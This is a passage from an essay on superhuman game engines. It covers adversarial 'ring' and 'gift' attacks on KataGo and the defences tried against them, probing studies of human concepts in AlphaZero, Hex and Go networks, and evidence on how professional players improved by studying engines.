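From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 rounds of search per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against such networks, it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later networks and added two of their own. In one, they trained KataGo and an adversary in alternation for nine stages, with 18% of KataGo's training games played against the latest adversary. In the other, they trained a transformer through self-play. They then trained new attackers against every defence.

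| Network and defence | Attack | Defender's search, in rounds | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, with ring positions in training | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, also trained on the two attacks above | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
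| KataGo after nine stages | Ring around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine stages | Long ring with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine stages | The same long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences had some effect, since several attacks won less often than the original or failed against a longer search. Each network in the nine-stage training also learned to beat the adversaries it had met, but it did not learn a general defence against rings. To a person, the new rings look much like the old ones and are about equally easy to defend against.

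The transformer's failure weakens the part of Wu's explanation that depends on passing counts from neighbour to neighbour. The transformer didn't need to do this, yet it misjudged rings even on an 11-by-11 board. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause instead. If both sides misjudge rings in the same way, neither has a reason to attack one, so the results of games never expose the mistake.

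Rarity can't be the whole explanation either, because the nine-stage training included many games with rings. Wu addressed this in the discussion of *Beyond the board*, a post about the three defences. Fights around a ring vary in the size of the ring, the state of the group inside and the number of liberties on each side, among other things. These combine in an enormous number of ways, and an attacker needs to find only one that the defender has not learned. Wu thinks that what the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over well enough to fights around a ring.

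A hybrid of the two designs did better in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), reducing the original adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91% in games that began from 24 recorded openings. However, Tseng and colleagues' results show that success against an existing adversary is weak evidence of success against a new one.

### A gift of two stones

In the "gift" attack, which does not involve rings, KataGo places a stone that lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo apparently plays as if it could then take one back, but the rule against repeating a position prevents this. The attacker sets up the position so that capturing the two stones brings a large dead group back to life.

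KataGo's network trained under this rule and receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. Wu found that the raw network's outputs in these positions did not change when the version of the repetition rule changed. In ordinary games the same shape is usually harmless, because the stones arrive in a different order and nothing repeats. Wu's best guess is that the network has generalised too far from those cases.

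The mistake behind the gift attack is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than the mistake behind the ring attack. Pelrine succeeded with the gift attack when KataGo used one round of search per move, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 rounds, according to the project's web page *Positional adversarial training*. The ring attacks varied in difficulty. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 rounds with the first retrained version of the ring attack, but won with the larger ring against 4,096 rounds after two failed attempts.

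The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024. KataGo's training site announced stronger new networks in March and April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that KataGo has since released transformer networks. Neither greater strength in normal games nor the new design shows that the problem is gone, since the earlier transformer failed too. To find out, someone would have to train new attackers against the 2026 networks.

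### Shallow patterns or unfamiliar positions

These failures can be read as evidence that the networks never understood the game. Liberties are among the first things a beginner learns, and a beginner can count them around a ring as easily as along a line. A participant in the 2023 discussion argued that KataGo had learned a concept very close to a liberty, but different in rare positions. This is a real example of the problem that Budd and Scarfe illustrated with four imaginary queens. The results of ordinary games could not reveal the difference between the two concepts, but the adversary found positions that did.

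The failures also match the habit account, which predicts sudden large errors with no loss of confidence. They are evidence against Buckner's suggestion that a network's layers gradually remove irrelevant differences. Whether a doomed group closes into a ring can be irrelevant, yet KataGo's evaluation depends heavily on it.

The other reading is that KataGo's judgement is sound in the kinds of position it has practised. Its record against people supports this, because a player who regularly misjudged the safety of groups could not beat professionals. The adversary also had an advantage that no human challenger gets, because it played the same opponent repeatedly and that opponent never learned from its losses. Another participant in the discussion imagined someone querying a simulated Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, millions of times to find a weakness, and thought it borderline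 whether that person would really be the one beating Carlsen. People have blind spots too, including the Go conventions that AlphaGo showed to be wrong.

The comparison with people is only partly convincing. Once somebody explains the ring attack, a novice can defend against new versions of it, whereas KataGo needed many examples and still lost to new versions. People and networks learn differently, and this difference would remain even if both had the same number of blind spots.

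If Wu is right that the network adds up liberties along a group, "pattern matching" is too simple a description of the ring error. That procedure works for thousands of shapes the network has never seen, so it is more general than a list of remembered shapes. It is still the wrong procedure, and the network's output doesn't show when it fails. The gift attack fits the habit account better, because the network seems to treat a usually harmless shape as always harmless.

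### Checking a move that nobody can calculate

These attacks show that an engine's confidence is a poor reason to trust one particular move. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% in positions where it was about to lose. The attacks are not direct evidence against a move like AlphaGo's at P10, which came up in a fairly ordinary opening where no opponent had steered the game towards a known weakness. A good record in ordinary games supports an engine's unusual moves as a class, provided that the positions that follow also resemble those it trained on.

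A second engine would expose some errors. Wang and colleagues found that different versions of KataGo had different weaknesses, and an attack tuned to one often failed against another. But engines share the ring error. When Wu ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third independent engine on test positions, all three badly misjudged rings. An engine that learned by another method would be a better check, if it were strong enough.

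A check that takes less work is to make small edits to the board that should not matter, modelled on Wang and colleagues' pairs of boards. An analyst could change a stone that has no bearing on any group's safety, or move one in a settled corner, and see whether the engine still prefers the surprising move. A large swing would be a warning that the engine may be misjudging the position, but a stable preference would be weaker evidence that the move is sound, because the engine might make the same mistake on every edited board.

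More search helps most when a refutation lies within a few moves, as in the gift attack, and much less when a benefit is fifty half-moves away. Even on small boards, the evaluations of openings are not settled. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes a roughly 70% expansion of a collection of analysed openings for a board less than a quarter of the full size. Most openings previously rated as draws kept that rating, but the evaluations of some other variations changed greatly.

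Exact solving is the only check that does not depend on a learned evaluation. It is available only late in the game, but it gives an idea of how errors add up. Husna and Müller had KataGo, using 500 rounds of search per move, play on from won endgames against their perfect solver. In one set of endgames, KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of games. It had chosen a winning move 98.3% of the time in the same set with 100 rounds of search. Five or six independent choices at that rate would lose about the same share of games. The value of a long-horizon move also depends on many later choices, so the move might be right in theory and still fail for an engine that handles the follow-up badly.

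Husna and Müller also suggest measuring the engine's error separately for winning and losing moves. If the engine gives both about the same chance of success, it has misjudged the position, even if it happens to choose correctly. Running this test on many solved positions would show in which kinds of endgame the engine's estimates are reliable, but not whether they are also reliable on an open board.

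The most demanding check available for an open position would be to train one adversary to beat the engine from just after the surprising move, and another to beat it from just after the best ordinary alternative. If the first adversary did far better than the second, the engine's high estimate for the surprising move would depend on positions that the engine plays badly. If it did no better, the move could still be wrong, but an opponent trained to exploit the engine's mistakes would have found no extra weakness after it. This check would take a lot of computation. Training one of Tseng and colleagues' attackers to win over 60% of its games against KataGo, which was searching only 256 rounds a move, took the equivalent of 500 days on a single graphics processor.

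## Whether the reasons can be put into human concepts

An analyst may check a surprising engine move in every available way, find no flaw, and still not know why it is good. Players and researchers disagree about whether such a reason always exists. On one view, a strong move works because of something general about the position, such as an exposed king or a knight with nowhere to go, and a person who learned to notice it could play similar moves. On the other view, some good moves win because every defence happens to fail, each for a different reason, so they have no explanation shorter than the tree of variations that proves them.

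KataGo's wedge fits the first view, because an amateur could describe how the surrounding stones should be arranged for it to be a good move. The best evidence for the second view comes from chess endgames.

### Wins that experts could not explain

In the early 1990s the computer scientist Lewis Stiller found a position in which a king, rook and knight playing against a king and two knights need 243 moves to reach a simpler won ending against the best defence. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through wins of this kind and wrote that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday. The longest forced checkmate from a position with seven pieces takes 549 moves. A tablebase proves that each move in such a win brings the end one move closer, but this doesn't help a player who has to find the moves without one.

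People can still learn something from perfect play. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson had a program use a tablebase to defend with a rook against a queen, and the American grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with the queen within 50 moves. Browne failed, studied the ending, and then won on the fiftieth move from a position that perfect play wins in 31. He had learned a method that worked, although it was much slower than the tablebase's. Tablebase play may seem strange partly because it always takes the fastest win, and a slower win might be easier to explain.

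The claim that a move has no shorter explanation makes sense only for explanations that a person could remember and apply at the board. Without that restriction, a short explanation always exists, because the rules of chess and a few pages of code for building tablebases determine the value of every position, but running that code would take a huge amount of computation.

If a raw network picks the right move without search, the position must contain some regularity that makes searching the full tree unnecessary, even if the network needs 100 million parameters to exploit it. The best candidates for unexplainable moves are therefore in endgames that the networks also get wrong. Haque, Wei and Müller found some with only five pieces. Even these cases are uncertain, since a better network might exploit a regularity that Leela does not.

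### Chess concepts in AlphaZero's network

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so its network did not have to organise the game as people do. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it does so anyway. The researchers, who included former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, trained probes to read human chess concepts from the activations after each of the network's 20 blocks, and repeated this at many points in a training run of one million steps.

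Some of the concepts were parts of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. The researchers programmed another 116 themselves, including whether a player has both bishops and whether a pawn is pinned to its king. They took the test positions from 100,000 human games.

In many cases, probe accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 training steps, then rose quickly. In the trained network, accuracy increased over the early blocks and typically levelled off after about the tenth. One exception was whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move, which a player has to look one move ahead to answer. Accuracy on that concept kept rising through the whole network.

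McGrath and colleagues also measured how well the concepts predicted AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. Material and space began to matter after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 and became much more important from about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the piece values that best predicted the estimate were close to those in beginners' books, with a queen worth about nine pawns.

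Before seeing any of these results, Kramnik compared games between four versions of AlphaZero from the same training run. He thought the version from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 because it understood material better. He also thought the version from step 64,000 understood king safety better than its opponent, which underestimated its attacks and long-term sacrifices. AlphaZero learned what pieces are worth before it learned when to give them up, although its sacrifices can look as if they ignore material.

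AlphaZero's later layers match human concepts less completely. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score became harder to read from them. Its threats score became easier to read at first, then harder as AlphaZero grew stronger. The researchers also used an automatic method to split the later layers' activations into recurring patterns, most of which they could not explain. They suggest that these layers either choose the move or compute something that was not on their list of concepts.

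In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a chess transformer with 270 million parameters. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones, which they describe as drifting towards "alien representations". A less dramatic possibility is that once the network has nearly computed its move, it no longer needs a separate record of who controls the centre.

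### The same question in Hex and Go

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied the best Hex network Andy Jones had trained, using nine ideas that Hex players learn. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces of one colour can be connected through either of two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other.

Besides training probes, the researchers tested whether the program could use each idea, building 100 boards per idea. On most of these, the opponent attacked the connection and only the correct replies won. The full search began to pass these tests before the policy network did, so the network apparently learned to suggest replies that the search had already found, as one would expect from self-play.

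The probes detected a connection best in the final layers when completing it would win the game at once, but in the middle layers when it would only help later. A person looking for the reason behind a move with a long-term purpose might therefore do better to start in the middle of a network than at the end.

Lovering and colleagues point out that every board in their tests had a nearly finished chain, so a program could do well just by stopping the opponent from winning on the next turn. But the scores for the different ideas differed slightly, which suggests that the program was not relying on that rule alone.

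Go players use many terms that nobody can define exactly, so Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used players' own words in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*. They collected about 10,000 games with move-by-move comments from volunteer reviewers, and trained probes to predict from a network's activations which of 30 Go terms a comment would mention. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a position whose comment used the term higher than one whose comment did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

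| What the probe predicts | Network that imitates people | ELF OpenGo, trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes defined by a rule, such as eyes and cuts (average) | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Go terms in comments (average) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| "Pincer" | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "Wall" | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| "Force" | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The probes detected the rule-defined shapes best in early layers and the reviewers' terms best in later ones. Scores were lower for the terms partly because reviewers leave out what everyone can see and mention things that never happened in the game.

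### Why a readable concept is not yet a reason

A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with a concept. The word "opponents" is not a Go term, but Tomlin and colleagues predicted its appearance with scores of 0.85 and 0.89, better than for most Go terms. Presumably reviewers use the word more in some kinds of position than in others, so the networks need not contain anything corresponding to it.

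A network may also represent a concept without using it much. Stockfish 8 has a score called imbalance, which gives a bonus for certain combinations of pieces. McGrath and colleagues could read this score from AlphaZero's early layers but not from its last block, and it had almost no effect on the network's estimate of who would win.

Even a concept that a network uses may not explain why it plays better than people. Of the two Go networks in the table, the one that imitates people reached the level of a good amateur, while ELF OpenGo was one of the strongest engines of its time. Yet their scores across all the words tested were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.97. If both networks represent walls and pincers about equally well, the difference in strength must come mostly from something else, such as how they weigh these things or things they represent that have no name.

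Some preferences may have no chess reason. In the Spanish opening, Black has two main replies on the third move that experts consider about equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting numbers. In two runs, the network gave a knight move priors of 93% and 89%, and in the other two it gave a pawn move 89% and 86%. Half of the runs would contradict any explanation that made the knight move clearly better. More likely, the moves are nearly equal, one of them got ahead early in each run, and self-play then reinforced the lead. Something similar could be true of AlphaGo's shoulder hit, which had several alternatives of about the same value.

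To show that a concept was the reason for a move, researchers would have to change the network's representation of that concept and see whether the move changed. None of these studies did so. Plausible explanations can fail this test, as Lin and colleagues found with the checkmate that BT4 missed.

### Searching for ideas that people lack

Checking a network against a list of human concepts can reveal only the concepts it shares with people. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

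The researchers first compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. They ran 17,184 positions through the network and counted how many independent directions were needed to describe the activations. (If two numbers always rise and fall together, they count as one direction.) In layer 19, near the end of the main network, describing the activations took 7,857 directions for human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, or 5% more. In the policy layer, the figures were 6,544 and 6,771. The network's input took about the same number for both, 730 for human games and 728 for AlphaZero's, so AlphaZero's board positions were not more varied.

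The researchers take the extra directions as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human games. But the network was trained only on AlphaZero's games, so the extra directions may instead reflect finer distinctions among positions of that kind. The count also gives useless directions the same weight as important ones.

To find a particular concept, the researchers used AlphaZero's search. They took a position, the line of play that the search preferred, and a line that it rejected because it had a worse evaluation or fewer visits. They then looked for a list of numbers v, one for each activation in the layer, such that

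v · a(t) ≥ v · b(t) for every step t

Here a(t) stands for the activations t half-moves along the preferred line, b(t) stands for those at the same point in the rejected line, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The preferred line must score at least as high on v as the rejected line at every step. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Of the lists that met the conditions, they chose the one with the smallest total size, which makes most of its entries zero.

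Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 in the preferred line and 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the rejected one. A list v that is zero except in second place would separate the two lines, and the second activation would be the candidate for the purpose of the preferred line. In a layer with 16,384 activations, many different lists could separate a single pair of lines, so the researchers added comparisons with lines that branched off from the preferred one at later moves. They treat each resulting v as a direction in the space of activations and call it a concept.

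This definition includes plans that no one could name, but it covers only concepts that correspond to a direction in the network's activations. It also assumes that one concept explains the whole plan, although the researchers accept that many plans combine several.

### Sorting out what is new and what can be taught

Most directions found this way are useless. Some fit only the position they came from, and others correspond to things every player knows. Schut and colleagues reduced the second problem by starting from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. Whatever separated the two versions must have come late in training.

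The researchers next kept only the concepts that another network could learn. For each direction, they collected other positions in which that direction separated the preferred line from a rejected one. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the earlier version to match the final version's policy on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

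A direction that fits only one position would fail this test, because practice on other examples would not help. Students trained on positions that shared a concept learned faster than students trained on random positions, and also improved more on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, a student played the concept's positions as well as AlphaZero had after another 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. The test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

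The last filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each candidate direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of main directions in human games. They kept a candidate only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 passed both filters.

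Novelty here means that a direction is less typical of the sampled human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. Grandmasters might know an idea but rarely play it, perhaps because it is risky against a human opponent. The filter can't distinguish such an idea from one that has never occurred to anyone.

### Four grandmasters

The researchers recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. The players first tried to solve the puzzles unaided, then studied them with AlphaZero's calculated lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Nobody told the players which puzzles belonged together or described a concept in words.

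| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The four players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. All four improved, one of them by only a single puzzle. If studying had made no difference and each player's score had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all four improving would have been one in sixteen.

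The results for the 13 concepts were more mixed, with scores rising on eight, staying the same on three and falling on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. Because scores change by whole puzzles, the usual calculation can't give an error below about 0.3 for these counts and this average. The gain is then at most 2.7 times its standard error, rather than seven times. It is probably still more than luck, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be if the published error were correct.

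A larger problem is that the players had no control condition, whereas some of the network students trained on random positions as a control. The grandmasters may have learned only that the answers in this study tended to be strange, and so looked harder for quiet or unnatural moves in the final round. The researchers raise this possibility, but reply that players at this level are hard to prime in this way because they look for non-obvious ideas all the time. This is reasonable, but one would expect the first grandmaster's rise from none to five under either explanation.

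Researchers could separate the two explanations without recruiting more champions by drawing half of the last round's puzzles from concepts the player had not studied. A rise in scores only on the studied half would mean that the players had learned the concepts, while an equal rise on both halves would mean that they had learned something about AlphaZero's style of play or about the test. The study shows that top players can choose AlphaZero's moves more often after seeing examples of its play, but it doesn't show how long this lasts or whether it makes them stronger.

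The grandmasters saw moves and variations but no stated principle. If they did learn, they learned in the way Simon describes, by coming to recognise a kind of position. Someone could acquire AlphaZero's judgement this way without being able to explain it any better than AlphaZero can, so an idea may be learnable even if nobody can put it into words.

### A bishop that goes out and comes back

In one of the puzzles, the reason for AlphaZero's move can be stated in a sentence. On White's ninth move, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, which develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, to g5. Black can attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The bishop has then taken two moves to reach a square it could have reached in one, but Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

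| Move | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Bishop to g5 | Pawn to h6 |
| 10 | Bishop back to e3 | Castles, putting the king on g8 |
| 11 | Knight captures on d4 | Pawn recaptures on d4 |
| 12 | Queen takes that pawn | Knight to g4, exposing the queen to Black's bishop |
| 13 | Pawn takes the knight on g4 | Bishop takes the queen |
| 14 | Bishop takes the bishop on d4 | |

White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which are worth three points less, and then continues developing pieces. White's bishop is on the long diagonal leading towards Black's king, and Black no longer has a bishop to oppose it.

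The later queen sacrifice works because Black's pawn is on h6, which leaves Black's king vulnerable and White better. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be lost. The bishop move can therefore be explained briefly as provoking the weakness that makes the sacrifice good. This explanation identifies one detail of the position and what would happen without it, which many comments on engine moves would not do.

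Even with the explanation, a player still has to see eleven half-moves ahead to find the sacrifice and then judge the final position, which has no forced win. Black could also have played differently along the way. A player who knows the reason knows what to look for, but not whether it will work in another position.

The second published puzzle for the same concept makes that concept harder to state in general terms. White makes a quiet queen move to d2, and AlphaZero's line continues for another 22 half-moves. In that line White gives up the b-pawn, one of the pawns in front of White's own king, to open the position. After seeing the line, the grandmaster understood much of it and explained that the queen stops a knight move, protects a pawn, and stands better if the b-pawn advances later. These reasons are ordinary, but the grandmaster called the pawn advance "not natural".

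The connection between the two puzzles is much less clear. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic aims, often by improving the placement of pieces. That description would cover a large part of good chess. They also measured how the concept relates to named ones, and found links with space and with recapturing material. The player who studied this concept went from zero correct answers out of four to two.

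Another of their concepts has an equally vague label, roughly piece manoeuvres that span the whole board. In the example, nearly all White's strong pieces are aimed at the black king, and most players would continue the attack by taking on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to c1 to regroup on the other side, which is the only way to keep an advantage. The label describes this plan fairly, but it would not help anyone decide when to stop an attack.

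Both sides of the dispute can cite some of these examples. A strong player can often explain an individual move after seeing the line, but the property that AlphaZero's network treats as common to several such moves may have no useful name. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and longer account of the project, also concedes that some of the positions call for calculation rather than general principles.

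### Explaining a position stone by stone

In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) tried to turn the judgement of KataGo's value network into explicit rules. They chose five white and five black stones in a position, left the other stones in place, and ran the network on all 1,024 boards they could make by keeping or removing each of the ten. They measured White's advantage in log odds.

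The results show which stones matter as a group. For two stones, the joint effect is

v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

If White's advantage is 0 with neither stone, 0.2 with only the first, 0.1 with only the second and 0.8 with both, the joint effect is 0.5, the amount left after subtracting each stone's separate effect. The same method works for larger groups. The researchers also included effects that appear when any one stone of a group is present.

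The main finding is that more than 90% of the effects were small. Adding up all the effects reproduces the network's output, but that would be true of any function of ten stones, including a random one. About 100 to 250 important effects usually remained in a position, which is still far too many for a player to use, and they cover only ten of the stones. Zhou and colleagues had also adjusted their method to favour small groups, so the remaining shapes are simple partly because of the method.

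They then picked out combinations of stones that appeared in many of the effects and showed them to professional players, who were also co-authors. Some combinations matched human judgement. In one position, a white stone lowered the value of the group it joined, and the professionals agreed that it was a wasted move. Other combinations confused the professionals. They could not say why one set of three stones counted 1.00 in White's favour while another set, which shared two of those stones, counted 1.15 in Black's favour. On this scale, 1.00 is enough to raise a 50% chance of winning to 73%.

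These puzzling shapes may be new Go knowledge or errors. Removing several stones creates boards that would never occur in a game, and KataGo's evaluations can be badly wrong even on boards from real games. The method also explains only the value network's estimate for a whole position, not the policy network or the search, so it would not show why KataGo chose a particular move.

### Rules that a player could remember

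In *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, Krishnan and Martens (2022) wrote seven chess tactics as simple logical rules. They adapted the rules from patterns that a program called PAL learned in 1992, not from a neural engine. One rule suggests any move that lets a piece attack the enemy king and another piece at once. Others describe pins, checks and similar threats.

Krishnan and Martens applied the seven rules to 325,830 positions from games on Lichess and measured how much worse the suggested moves were than the best ones, according to Stockfish 14 looking one half-move ahead. Random legal moves scored 328, and all seven rules did worse, scoring from 339 to 748. When the standard was Maia, a network that imitates weak players, five of the seven did better than random moves. They conclude that following the rules produces play like a beginner's.

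The comparison with random moves is not quite fair, because each rule was scored only in the positions where it applied, and mistakes may be more serious there than in the average position. But the poor results have an obvious explanation. The rule about attacking two pieces applies even when the opponent can capture the attacker. Its author could add that exception, then another for an attacker that is protected, then another for a protector that is pinned. Each exception makes the rule more reliable but harder to remember, and brings it closer to the tree of variations it was meant to replace.

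Exceptions probably pile up faster for some moves than for others. For the bishop move to g5, the pawn on h6 explains much of the choice. For the 243-move endgame, nobody has found a rule that explains much of the play. Anders Kierulf thought that AlphaGo's shoulder hit helped to make its early peep at move 15 work. An analyst could test this in the same way as the pawn on h6, by taking the peep and Lee's answer off the board and running KataGo on the position before move 37. If KataGo no longer chose P10, the peep would be part of the reason for the move. If it still chose P10, Kierulf's explanation would describe a useful later effect of the stone, but not why the move was good.

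## What human players have learned from such moves

A player can learn from an engine's move by copying it whenever the same position comes up, without knowing why it is good. Learning the engine's judgement also requires noticing when a difference elsewhere on the board makes the move wrong. Both kinds of learning bring a player's moves closer to the engine's, so they are hard to tell apart in game records.

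### New openings in backgammon

By the early 1990s, backgammon players were learning from TD-Gammon, a neural network program built by Gerald Tesauro of IBM that learned by playing against itself. It looked at most two or three half-moves ahead, so its strength came mainly from how well it evaluated positions.

With an opening roll of 5-1, experts used to leave a piece alone on a valuable point near home and hope to protect it on the next turn, although 15 of the opponent's 36 possible rolls would hit it. TD-Gammon instead separated its two rearmost pieces. Experts checked this with rollouts, playing the position out many times after each move with new dice rolls and comparing the average results. Tesauro reported in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) that the best players had come to agree with the program's choice.

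A rollout is a better check than the program's own estimate because it counts the results of finished games, although the program's mistakes still affect those results when it plays both sides. Players could adopt the new opening without being able to judge positions as well as TD-Gammon. Every game of backgammon starts from the same position with one of 15 rolls, so a player can memorise the best move for each. Go positions rarely repeat after the first few moves, so copying a program's moves should help a Go player less.

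### Grading 5.8 million moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made in the first 60 moves of games between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they subtracted from 100 the difference between KataGo's estimates of the player's winning chances after that move and after KataGo's own choice. A move that left the player with a 52% chance when KataGo's choice would have left 55% scored 97.

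The average quality of professional play hardly changed for 66 years, then began to climb in 2016 and 2017. In a popular essay about a graph of this trend, Henrik Karlsson at first concluded that the weakest professionals had overtaken the strongest players of the past. He later corrected this, because the band around the line shows the uncertainty in the average, not the range among players.

To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not played in any earlier game in the collection. After AlphaGo this move suddenly came earlier, although it should come later as the collection grows. These new moves also improved. Before AlphaGo they scored 0.61 points lower than familiar moves at the same stage of the game, and afterwards only 0.09 points lower.

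This is weak evidence that novelty caused the improvement. Familiar moves improved by about 0.60 points and first new moves by about half a point more, but each game has only one first new move, so the extra improvement averages less than a hundredth of a point per move over 60 moves. Leaving known paths early might also lead to better moves later in the game, which this calculation would miss. Shin and colleagues write only that novelty "may have improved" decisions. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a researcher named Lanctot is less careful and attributes the players' improvement directly to the creative moves of superhuman AI.

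### Memorised corners

The improvement in professionals' play does not seem to come only from memorising the engines' openings, a possibility Shin and colleagues tested in several ways. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% had improved as well. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games had reached a new sequence by move 21. Players' replies improved even immediately after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line. The rise in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 engine moves to the collection, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, so that a player who copied one of those sequences would no longer count as original.

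In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale argues that these tests misunderstand what Go players memorise. Players learn sequences for a single corner, called joseki, and the four corners have little effect on one another early in the game, so four familiar corners can make a board that nobody has seen before. In one of the author's practice games, the position was new by move 7, but through move 36 both players made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board. The author reports making only five to ten real decisions before move 60 in a typical tournament game.

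The same argument weakens the other tests. Early in the game, more than ten moves may be about equally good, and players know many of the moves the engine likes besides its first choice. If an opponent plays the engine's third choice, the position is probably still one that players have memorised, and a player who chooses such a move may also be copying the engine.

In *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) used Leela Zero to evaluate 1.3 million moves from whole games between Korean professionals. On average, a human move left the player's chance of winning 3.52 percentage points lower than the engine's choice would have. By March 2020 this gap had narrowed for each player's first 50 moves, but there was no clear change from move 51 to move 140.

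tuesdaybornwhale takes this to mean that improvement stopped around move 60 of the game, before the important decisions. But the 2021 study counted each player's moves separately, so the gains lasted until about move 100 of the game. Memorised corners are a less convincing explanation for better play between moves 60 and 100, when the corners have usually begun to affect one another. They may still explain most of the earlier gains.

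Professionals showed no improvement after move 100, which suggests that what they learned did not carry over to the rest of the game. The measure may also have missed some later progress, because making smaller mistakes late in the game may have had little effect on players' scores. As tuesdaybornwhale points out, a one-point mistake can lower a player's chance of winning by 10 to 20 percentage points in an even opening but by almost nothing once one side is far ahead.

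Shin, Kim and Kim conclude from the timing of the gains that people learned from engines' reasoning and not from their moves alone. Korean professionals improved only slightly in the year and a half after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, when they could study its moves but not run the program. They improved much more after October 2017, when Leela Zero became freely available and players could see, for any position, the moves an engine had considered, its estimate for each and the continuation it predicted.

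The researchers also compared players who had access to engines with players doing military service, who mostly did not. The soldiers' moves showed no comparable improvement. However, soldiers could play at most one tournament a month and saw less of colleagues who were studying with engines. Access to Leela Zero also gave players far more material to memorise. The timing therefore shows that having an engine helped more than seeing its published games, but it does not show that players absorbed the engine's judgement.

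*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in 749,190 moves. Players agreed with the engine more often and made fewer and smaller errors, with the largest gains early in the game. Young players improved more than older ones, perhaps because they were quicker to change their judgement or had more time to memorise.

A more direct test would use positions from around move 80 of games played before 2016, which have no modern sequences in the corners. Researchers could make a second version of each position by moving one distant stone so that KataGo's top move changes. Players who had learned some of the engine's judgement should change their choice more often than players who had learned only local patterns.

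### The early 3-3 invasion

Go players often start by taking the 4-4 point, where the fourth lines from two edges cross. This leaves room for the opponent to invade the corner at the 3-3 point. Teachers used to warn against invading there early in the game. The invader gets a small, safe territory, but the defender gets a wall facing the rest of the board, and a wall seems most valuable when the board is nearly empty. After a stronger version of AlphaGo invaded this way in online games around the start of 2017, professionals took up the move, and it is now routine.

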